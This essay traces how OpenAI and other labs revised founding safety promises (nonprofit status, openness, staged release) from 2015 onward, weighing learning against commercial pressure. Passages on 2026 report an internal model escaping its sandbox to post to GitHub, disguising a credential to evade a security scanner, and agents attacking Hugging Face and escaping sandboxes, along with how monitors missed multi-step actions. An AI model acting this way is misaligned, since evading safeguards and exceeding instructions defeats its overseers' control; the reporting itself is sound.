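# How frontier AI labs revised their founding safety rationales, 2015 to 2024

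## The founding promises and why they were called safety measures

Frontier AI labs are companies and institutes that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. Several began by promising to publish their research, work without profit, or release models slowly. They justified these promises at least partly on safety grounds, but dropped or rewrote most of them between 2015 and 2024. One explanation is that the labs learned things about AI that made the promises look unwise. A competing explanation is that they needed money and feared their rivals, and the promises made it harder to raise funds and compete. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the labs originally promised, which was often less than people remember.

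Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit in December 2015, but its business is now a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Google DeepMind began in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in 2021. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg co-founded as Facebook in 2004 and still controls, has run an AI research lab since 2013. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and controls it.

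### The announcement of 11 December 2015

OpenAI introduced itself in a short blog post by Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, who had just left Google to direct its research. Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, were its co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole".

The commitments in the post vary considerably in strength. As a nonprofit, OpenAI would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" papers, blog posts or code, but not required to. The firmest promise is that any patents "will be shared with the world". Donors including Musk, Altman and Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

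The $1 billion pledge was partly a signal. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that a figure of $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google or Facebook were spending, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of founders' emails that OpenAI and the later lawsuit made public. Most of the money never came. In March 2024 OpenAI (2024) reported receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

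The legal papers are firmer than the blog post about profit but weaker about openness. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware three days before the launch and attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, rules out "the private gain of any person" and dedicates the nonprofit's property irrevocably to its purposes. It says the corporation "will seek to open source" its technology "when applicable", and both "seek" and "when applicable" leave room to keep technology closed. OpenAI went further in its September 2016 application for tax exemption, which included specific statements of intention. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the US tax authority that it did not plan any role in developing commercial products and intended to make its research freely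 available.

### Why a nonprofit would be safer

A company's shareholders may want a product sold before anyone knows whether it is safe, while a lab without shareholders can wait or decide not to build it. Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, told Shelly Fan (2015) that month in *Inside OpenAI* that if AI one day became dangerous, nobody should want a big for-profit company to have a huge lead in it, because its incentives are "not necessarily aligned with what is good for humanity".

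Karpathy also told Fan that OpenAI was "not currently actively working on AI safety" and that much of its planned research looked conventional. So the safety case of December 2015 rested almost wholly on who would hold advanced AI and on what terms, not on any technique for keeping AI under control. OpenAI's structure and publication policy were its safety measures at the start, which is why the later changes to them matter so much.

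Within days, the philosopher Patrick Lin observed that removing the financial incentive does not remove every way for things to go wrong, and asked who would define a good outcome for all, in remarks reproduced by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). His remarks limit the founders' argument but do not refute it, because a nonprofit structure does remove one motive for haste, even though ambition, error and rivalry remain.

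### Why openness would be safer

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and pointed out that these can have different effects. When OpenAI's founders promised openness, they mainly meant publishing their research and code.

They argued, roughly, that if one organisation alone had AI far more capable than anyone else's, nobody could resist if its leaders had bad aims or merely made a bad mistake. If many people and institutions had AI of about the same strength, a bad actor would face many others who were equally well equipped. Altman had emailed this conclusion to Musk in June 2015, describing individual empowerment as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

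The best objection came six days after the launch, in the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Alexander imagined a race between a careful developer, who tests an AI for as long as it takes, and a careless one, who wants to finish first. Because the careless developer is faster, the careful one can win only by having better ideas and keeping them secret, which it can't do if it publishes them. Alexander conceded that the founders' plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, since many similar systems could then balance one another. But if AI quickly went from modest to superhuman ability (a "hard takeoff"), or proved difficult to control, there would be no period in which that balance could form. Bostrom later similarly concluded that openness may make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but can also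 make the race closer, so that developers who pause for safety lose.

Whether openness is a safety measure therefore depends on facts about AI that nobody knew in 2015. A lab that later called openness dangerous could have honestly learned something new, or it could have made the claim because secrecy had come to serve its interests.

The founders did not promise to publish everything. Altman planned in November 2015 to write into the bylaws that any technology that might endanger humanity needed the board's consent before release. Karpathy told Fan that the lab was "not obligated to share everything" and that its name was in that sense a misnomer, though sharing would be the default. Sutskever wrote in a January 2016 email that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew nearer. OpenAI stated the limit most clearly in public on a mission page from about 2017, where it wrote, "We will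 not keep information private for private benefit", but added that it expected in the long term to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. Later secrecy can therefore be judged by its purpose, since the promise allowed secrecy for safety from early on but not for commercial advantage.

OpenAI no longer follows the practice but still makes the underlying argument. In its current principles, it prefers power held "in a decentralized way by people" to power held by a handful of companies. It now proposes to achieve this by putting general AI into as many hands as possible, which a company can do by selling access to a model whose workings it keeps secret.

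### A counterweight to Google

The founders had Google in mind, though the announcement does not name it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. A second strong lab, with no owners to enrich, would at least keep the most capable AI from belonging to one company by default.

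Musk has since given a neater account. Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he recalled a quarrel about AI safety with Google's co-founder Larry Page and then asked, "What would be the opposite of Google? An open-source non-profit" (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, 2026). He was a litigant recalling events from more than ten years earlier, and he also owns a competitor. Altman's email of May 2015 supports the part about Google, but the rest is less well supported. Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and specifically chose not to, yet on 20 November 2015 he had written to Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that no record existed of a promise to Musk to stay a nonprofit forever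 or to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Savitt was also arguing a case, but the certificate's hedged wording supports him on openness.

The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* objected to the counterweight idea itself. It argued that however dangerous DeepMind might have been alone, having a credible close competitor to race made it more dangerous, and that OpenAI's published results would help create more competitors with less interest in safety.

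The plan to counterbalance Google was also in tension with the promises to be a nonprofit and to be open. OpenAI needed researchers and computing power on something like Google's scale, but a nonprofit cannot sell shares to pay for them, and an open lab gives its discoveries to Google too. By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit. Whether one describes what happened next as learning what the mission cost or as giving in to competition, the tension was there from the start.

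### "As is possible safely"

One sentence of the announcement exists in two wordings, only one of which makes safety a limit on distribution. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a copy on launch day. In that copy, *OpenAI Announced* (2015), Brockman and Sutskever want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, as stored in June 2026, the sentence ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

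OpenAI launched with the longer wording. The blogger Patrick Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, posted the full text with "safely" in it at 11:55 that night, and the news agency AFP quoted the same words from OpenAI's website the next day, in *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015). It is less clear when OpenAI removed the word. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated 11 December, already has "as possible" without "safely", and so does Alexander's essay of 17 December. But both joined separate phrases of the announcement with an ellipsis, and the writers may have trimmed the ending themselves. Two writers are unlikely to have made the same slip, so it seems more likely than not that OpenAI changed the wording within the first week. The word was gone by June 2016, when Nonprofit Quarterly (2016)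 quoted the whole sentence without it.

The qualification was added late. In drafts they exchanged on 8 December, Musk and Altman both wrote of spreading AI "as broadly as possible", and neither included the word. It is not known who added it, who removed it, or why. An editor could have cut the phrase simply because it was clumsy. OpenAI also kept talking about safety after the edit. In June 2016 it described its mission as being "to build safe AI" and to spread the benefits widely (OpenAI, 2016). The edit matters because people quote both versions of the sentence, but it is not evidence of a motive.

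### Staged release

The third safety rationale, staged release, appeared in 2019 and rests on a nearly opposite idea. A lab releases a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and leaves time between steps to look for harm. OpenAI first did this with GPT-2, a model that writes text.

The reasoning behind staged release is that a lab cannot recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone to run and alter it, once it has released them. If the lab releases a weaker version first, outsiders can find misuses and build defences while mistakes do less harm. For this to work, the lab has to look for harm during the pause between releases and be able to change its next step based on what it finds. It also helps if no rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. Staged release treats wide possession of AI as a possible hazard until someone has checked, a change from the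 openness of 2015, which treated it as a protection.

Two later practices resemble OpenAI's early policy of giving its work away. With API access, customers use a model over the internet while the lab keeps the weights, so the lab can watch for abuse and cut users off. With iterative deployment, which OpenAI adopted later, the lab releases successive models widely and learns about safety from their use. Both practices have a safety argument behind them but also bring in customers, so the motive is much harder to judge than it was under the early policy.

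### Promises and reversals by date

A change counts as a reversal if the lab later does what its earlier rationale counted against, and as a revision if the change is smaller. Labs announced some of these changes. OpenAI's own timeline (OpenAI, 2024) dates its "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns and gave any excess to the nonprofit, to March 2019. A 2020 agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, which Musk called "the opposite of 'open'", according to Michigan Public (2026). Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*. Other changes were quiet. The software developer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings and found that the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" disappeared in 2018.

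Two of OpenAI's revisions continued past 2024. In October 2025 it agreed to terms with the California Attorney General (2025) that require the directors of its public benefit corporation to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. In April 2026 it issued new principles that omitted its 2018 promise to step aside for a safer project (Euronews, 2026). In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

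| Date | Lab | Promise or change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Launches as a nonprofit, encourages publication, promises to share patents |
| September 2016 | OpenAI | Tells the tax authority it plans no commercial products |
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Issues a charter: expects to publish less for safety's sake, and will stop competing with a safety-minded project that nears AGI first |
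| June 2018 | Google | Issues AI principles that rule out weapons |
| 2018 | OpenAI | Cuts open sharing from the mission in its tax filing |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Begins the staged release of GPT-2, completed in November |
| March 2019 | OpenAI | Creates the capped-profit company under the nonprofit |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | Offers its GPT-3 models through API access and keeps the weights |
| 2020 | OpenAI | Grants Microsoft an exclusive licence |
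| January 2023 | OpenAI | Takes $10 billion from Microsoft |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Withholds GPT-4's size and training data, citing competition and safety |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Issues its Responsible Scaling Policy: will pause if safeguards lag behind its models' abilities |
| July 2024 | Meta | Zuckerberg argues that open weights are safer and commits Meta to them |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Proposes turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation |
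| February 2025 | Google | Removes the weapons pledge from its principles |
| July 2025 | Meta | Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be careful about what it open-sources |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Completes the change to a public benefit corporation |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Issues principles without the 2018 promise to step aside |

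## The case that the labs learned from experience

OpenAI's founders had to choose a legal form and a publication policy in 2015, before anyone knew what a powerful AI system would look like, how much it would cost to build or what people would do with it. People who defend the labs' later changes of course start from the premise that a lab would be negligent if it kept to its first plan while the technology changed. They have to show that the labs changed their plans mainly because of what they learned about AI, but not that every change was wise.

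Altman made this argument in February 2023 in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Two of its footnotes, which appear in the Alignment Forum's copy, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, explain OpenAI's largest changes. The founders had not expected scaling (improving models by training bigger ones with more computing power) to matter as much as it did. Altman writes that when they realized it was critical, they also realized they could not raise enough money as a nonprofit. He also writes that they had been wrong to think they should release everything, and now had to work out how to share access safely. Sutskever said much the same a few weeks later ("we were wrong").

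OpenAI learned that scaling required a great deal of money, so that footnote fits both explanations. It is harder to tell whether the labs' beliefs about safety also changed, and whether those beliefs affected what they did.

### One jump or many steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states the changed beliefs most fully and contrasts two views of how AGI might arrive.

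In the discontinuous picture, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly changes the world. Labs can then learn little about AGI from today's systems, because AGI will be a different kind of thing. They can only practise, by treating a weak model as if it were dangerous so that they have the right habits when a dangerous one arrives. OpenAI says it took this approach when it held back GPT-2, but Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, has disputed that account.

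OpenAI now sees progress toward AGI as continuous, with the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". On this view, each system resembles the one before it, so the current model's faults and misuses help predict the next one's. Many of them appear only in use, since no lab can think of everything that millions of people will try. While models are weak, mistakes do fairly little harm, and the lab can correct them before it builds something stronger. Meanwhile, the public and governments get used to the technology. If all this is right, withholding a model carries a safety risk, because everyone then has less practice when the next, stronger model arrives. OpenAI therefore concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

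The argument assumes that successive models are similar enough for lessons to carry over, and that labs have enough time between models to learn those lessons and act on them. If either assumption fails, releasing the current model may still be useful or profitable, but it does much less to make the next one safe.

OpenAI has varied in how harshly it judges its early caution. In the original text of the 2025 document, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI described the caution that follows from the discontinuous picture as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. On its page, OpenAI now calls that caution "outsized" and presents it as a source of safety lessons. In April 2026 Altman was blunter, calling the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credited that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

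Altman's 2023 essay extends the argument from releasing models early to building them early. He writes that many people at OpenAI think the safest combination is for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. The reasoning is that hardware accumulates, so if researchers discover the key methods late, they will have a large stock of chips to run them on, and AI could improve very quickly. AI researchers call this stock a "compute overhang", and developing AI sooner leaves less of it. But the argument takes the growth of hardware as given, and OpenAI has since become one of the causes of that growth. In the April 2026 principles, Altman describes the company as buying "huge amounts of compute" and pushing to build data centres around the world.

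### What customers did with GPT-3

The best early evidence for learning by deployment is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Brundage and seven colleagues wrote after almost two years of selling API access. OpenAI had expected people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation and Codex, its programming model, for malware, and it had designed its rules and detection systems around those dangers. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

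OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke its rules. Staff came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. They also found that academic tests of language models often missed the problems they were seeing in practice, so they built their own measures of toxic output and their own classifiers for banned content. They used both to clean the data for later models. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for API access once it was more confident that it could catch abuse.

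OpenAI did learn from this experience, and it is hard to see how it could have learned the same things by thought alone. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI could only count the misuse it detected, and a competent influence operation is presumably harder to spot than spam for medical products. OpenAI also gathered these lessons after it began selling access in June 2020, so they can explain how it later ran the service but not why it chose to sell access.

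The same post reports that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3. OpenAI had trained this version to follow users' intentions as part of its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it also turned out to be a better product. The staff warned that safety and usefulness would not always coincide, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, at the expense of immediate profit.

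### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports a more serious lesson from an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let staff use it under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured.

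Earlier models had usually given up when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they run in, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post an experiment's results only on the company's internal chat, but the experiment's public instructions asked for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox to make one. In another case, it disguised an access credential to get past a security scanner while trying to retrieve solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI's existing controls judged actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that added up to something nobody would have approved.

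OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which it had been bad at. It also built a monitor that follows each session from start to finish and can stop it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

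OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, but it was one only in a narrow sense, because the users were OpenAI's own staff. The episode supports testing a model with a few people who watch it closely, which a lab could do without a public release. It also shows that a pause can't undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That was harmless, since the submission only contained a better way to train a small model.

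### Hilton's defence of OpenAI

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, published in August 2022, Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, vouched for the company's willingness to act on the evidence it gathered. Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft, but Hilton wrote that the views were his own, and some were awkward for the company. He counted about 30 researchers working on alignment and 100 on capabilities, and thought OpenAI should put more effort into alignment. If forced to choose, he would guess that OpenAI should slow its capabilities work.

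Hilton's main claim was that OpenAI and its critics disagreed largely about facts. Compared with the critics, OpenAI's leaders thought it more likely that AI would improve gradually, were more hopeful that experiments on capable models would solve alignment, and worried more about bad actors building AGI. He expected them to change their minds if the evidence against them was clear enough. He acknowledged that OpenAI released models to earn revenue, but said it also did so to learn, including about safety.

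Hilton has since taken much of this back. In May 2024, more than a year after leaving, he wrote that most of his individual points had been true when he made them, but he withdrew his claims that the leaders cared about reducing existential risk and that the disagreements were substantially about facts. He was now "less sure about what OpenAI leadership believed or cared about". In a March 2026 note, he wrote that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI and warned readers that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth".

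The note gives no examples, so it proves little about any particular statement. But Hilton's confidence in the leaders rested on his own impression of them, so once he withdrew that confidence, little support remained for that part of the case. The argument that labs learn about safety by deploying models is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character.

### Whether the lessons come in time

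The main objection is that labs may learn some lessons too late to use them. A commenter on Hilton's post argued that alignment is hard because things look fine early on and go wrong later. Another commenter divided the serious problems into those that will produce experimental evidence before it is too late and those that won't. However much weight a lab gives to experiments, it won't have results on the second kind in time. Hilton replied that by a disagreement about facts he had meant a disagreement about predictions, which arguments can also settle. He added that the leaders knew most of these arguments and had come to different conclusions.

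Altman heard the objection before he published his 2023 essay. His draft said deploying weaker systems would "avoid" a situation in which humanity has one shot to get AGI right. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told him this would not help with the one-shot problems Soares expected. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize" in the published version. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares complained that Altman had reworded sentences to allow for more views without changing his mind on the important disagreements.

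Other critics accept that labs can learn from deployment but doubt that OpenAI leaves itself time to do so. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander (2023) argued that a lab which took gradualism seriously would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and it was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander also offered a better argument for speed than OpenAI had made. He suggested that a careful lab with a lead should save it for the end, when the models are dangerous and researchers can learn more from studying them. He doubted that this would work, because competitors kept catching up within months.

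Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of 2025 but rejected the assumption of smooth progress. He argued that if capabilities grow exponentially, a lab that responds only to harm it can already observe will respond too late. He thought the policy was good only if the lab used it partly to find out when to stop.

OpenAI replies that it does not assume old lessons will hold. In the 2025 document it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. This answers the charge of complacency but doesn't explain how the lab would recognise in time that an old lesson no longer held.

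Events in 2026 tested the claim that the labs learned from experience. In July, OpenAI halted development after the disclosure that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In late September it paused training again and said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that another agent had escaped from a sandbox and that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI could still stop when these failures appeared, which the most pessimistic critics had not expected, but what it learned from the first did not prevent the second. The time between failures may also get shorter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief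 scientist, wrote in September that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026).

### What the learning view predicts

If the labs changed course because of something they learned, they should be able to name it, and it should predate the change. Altman names a discovery in his footnote on scaling, but in his footnote on openness he reports a new conclusion without saying what led to it.

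If the labs learned from experience, the reasons people there gave one another in private should also match the ones they gave the public. It would count against this view if a lab's leaders privately discussed a change as a commercial matter and then announced it as a safety measure. Private talk about money alone would not, since OpenAI openly said that it needed money. In April 2026 OpenAI promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but in the same document it gave no reason for dropping its 2018 promise to step aside.

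Finally, if the labs learned from experience, some of the resulting changes should have lost them money or slowed them down, because safety lessons would not always suit their finances. OpenAI says that its September 2026 pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). But it said this while urging rivals to accept shared limits, and it paused while lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down, so caution was probably not its only motive. The pause also came years after the reversals that need explaining. To support the learning view, we would need examples from before 2025 of changes that lost a lab money or slowed it down. InstructGPT doesn't qualify, because customers preferred the safer model.

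## The case that money and competition decided

If safety lessons drove the labs' reversals, some of those lessons should have led to changes that cost the labs money, but examples from before 2025 are hard to find. People who think money and competition decided the matter are not surprised by this. They disagree about how money influenced the labs, though, and evidence for one of their accounts can count against another. On the erosion account, the labs' leaders meant what they said at the start, but investors, products and equity later outweighed it. On the selection account, the leaders' sincerity hardly matters, because only labs that raise capital and release products stay at the frontier. On the harshest account, the founding reasons were a means of hiring researchers and winning goodwill from the beginning.

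### Erosion: leaders who gave way

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024. He and Sutskever had led its superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI much smarter than people. *OpenAI: Exodus* (Mowshowitz) reprints his full statement. Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time". He wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, despite OpenAI's public pledge of 20%. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research, news that *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying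 company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) relayed on the day Leike posted his statement.

Leike describes a decline over several years at a lab he had once admired, as the erosion account predicts. But he had been there for only about three years, having joined after OpenAI took on investors and began selling API access. His account is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI divided its computing power as a commercial lab, but not of why it became one.

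Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI was then telling departing staff that they would lose their equity unless they signed a lifetime promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, which at the time meant giving up 85% of his family's net worth. People rarely give up that much to make a complaint they don't believe. The agreements also make friendly farewells harder to interpret. Sutskever, who left in the same week as Leike, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Two years later, Musk's lawyers cited Sutskever's testimony when they attacked Altman's credibility.

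The journalist Karen Hao had described the erosion much earlier, in a February 2020 profile of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review. Drawing on three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews, she concluded that OpenAI had over time let "a fierce competitiveness and mounting pressure for ever more funding" wear away its ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Readers disagreed about the piece in an online discussion, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. One endorsed the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati's verdict that it had the tone of a hit piece "but without an actual hit". Another thought it fair to expect openness from a lab called OpenAI, and agreed with Hao that its press releases were exaggerated. Many of her sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check them. But she published almost three years before ChatGPT, so hindsight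 about OpenAI's later success didn't influence her account.

### The reply that influence costs money

OpenAI's leaders answer that the money served the mission. When Sutskever left, Brockman recalled that the two of them had raised more for the nonprofit than others thought possible, "but still far less than what was needed", and had then proposed a for-profit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported Altman's May 2026 testimony that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI. The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reported OpenAI's argument that as the company grows, the nonprofit's stake becomes more valuable and pays for more charitable work.

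The argument is that a safety-minded lab without capital has no influence. It has no frontier models of its own to study, and neither its rivals nor governments have much reason to listen to it. OpenAI already wrote on its mission page of about 2017 that by being at the forefront it could "influence the conditions under which AGI is created", so it did not invent this reasoning to excuse its investors.

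This is a good answer to anyone who objects to the fundraising itself, but a weaker one to Leike, who objected to how OpenAI used its resources. The argument could also justify any compromise that preserves a lab's influence by keeping it at the frontier, even a compromise on the safety work that the influence was supposed to serve. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), from legal experts, nonprofits and former employees, disputes the premise: "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission." The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and a lab could pursue that without building AGI first.

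### Selection: drift without bad faith

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure wears down companies' social missions. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and describes it as predicting "the slow death of prosocial corporate missions".

For AI labs, the argument is roughly that frontier models become more expensive with each generation and donors won't pay for them indefinitely, so a lab that wants to train the next one must attract investors or sell a product. A lab that refuses may keep its principles, but it soon has no frontier model, and people stop counting it as a frontier lab. The labs that remain are the ones that took investment or sold products. Anyone who studies only those labs will see one after another give up its promises, even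 if every leader was sincere.

*Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) points out that corporate AI researchers often come from universities, but cultures and priorities change once they work for a company. A corporation that invests hundreds of millions of dollars "expects returns, not Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards".

Safety commitments can also lose their force when control of a company changes. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, opposing a plan to end the nonprofit's control. They discussed OpenAI's 2018 promise to step aside for a safer project. They argued that shareholders in control of the company would instead want it to "race ahead to catch up", perhaps by cutting corners on safety, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

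Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, trace the problem to how OpenAI and Anthropic are structured. Each raises billions from people who want a profit, but lets self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to sacrifice for the mission. They call the resulting tension "potentially unmanageable". They predict conflict but not who will win, since the individuals guarding the mission could in principle overrule the investors.

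OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back within five days. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) calls this "a victory of the capitalists over the catastrophists", but only to the extent that the quarrel was about existential risk. The board itself said it fired Altman because it had lost confidence in his candour.

If selection explains the changes, replacing a lab's leaders would achieve little, and the remedy has to bind every competitor. Fan and Nguyen, who examined the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. A critic quoted by TIME thought self-regulation would become unenforceable without outside oversight, "even with the best of intentions", and called on governments to act.

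Selection explains only part of what the labs did. Competition may force a lab to raise money, but it doesn't determine which promises the lab breaks or whether it admits to breaking them. No rival made OpenAI threaten its former employees' equity or quietly remove open sharing from the mission statement in its tax filing. The labs also create some of the pressure they complain about, because each new model raises the amount the others must spend. A lab that kept its expensive promises and stayed at the frontier would be strong evidence against the selection account.

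### Instrument: the mission as a recruiting tool

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made the harshest charge in a declaration filed with the twelve employees' brief. He called OpenAI's charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and said the company had used its charter and mission "all along" to manipulate its workforce and the public (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Altman had denied knowing about the exit agreements, but documents then surfaced with his signature, and Markov concluded that Altman had lied to employees and was probably lying about the charter too. OpenAI's plan to restructure strengthened this view.

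The best argument for this account is that OpenAI seems to have used its promises as a tool and kept them only while they were useful. A new lab competing with Google for researchers could offer them a cause. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) credits OpenAI's nonprofit focus with helping it hire several leading researchers, including Sutskever. The twelve employees said that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit, and that some people had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. Sutskever's January 2016 email about becoming less open also mentioned that sharing helped with recruitment. OpenAI changed its structure later, when its need for capital had outgrown its need for idealists.

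Hao has moved some way towards this account since 2020. She told Big Think that when Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, "they already had an egotistical motive". In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), she argues that the mission is so vague that whoever is in charge can reinterpret it to gather talent, capital and resources. In Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future*, she also compared AI companies to colonial empires, each of which, she said, claimed to be morally better than its rivals and therefore to need enough strength to beat them. OpenAI's case for being a counterweight to Google follows that pattern. But an argument can serve ambition and still be sincere, so Hao's claim about how the mission is used is weaker than Markov's claim about the intentions behind it. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, still presents the book partly as a story of temptation, which suggests there was some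 virtue at the start.

There are good reasons to doubt that the founders were insincere from the start. The twelve employees worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, so none of them saw the founding. Sutskever was a prize recruit, but he also co-wrote the launch announcement, so it would be odd to say that its stated mission was meant to trick him. A nonprofit would also have been a burdensome disguise. Undoing it took nearly a year of negotiation with two attorneys general, and Musk had leaned towards an ordinary company in 2015. The idealists whom the mission attracted also later embarrassed OpenAI by resigning in public.

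No court has tested Markov's charge. The judge refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before her, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. The founders' private writings from the time, including Brockman's notes about a for-profit, are better evidence of their intentions than a later employee's inferences.

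### Who has a stake

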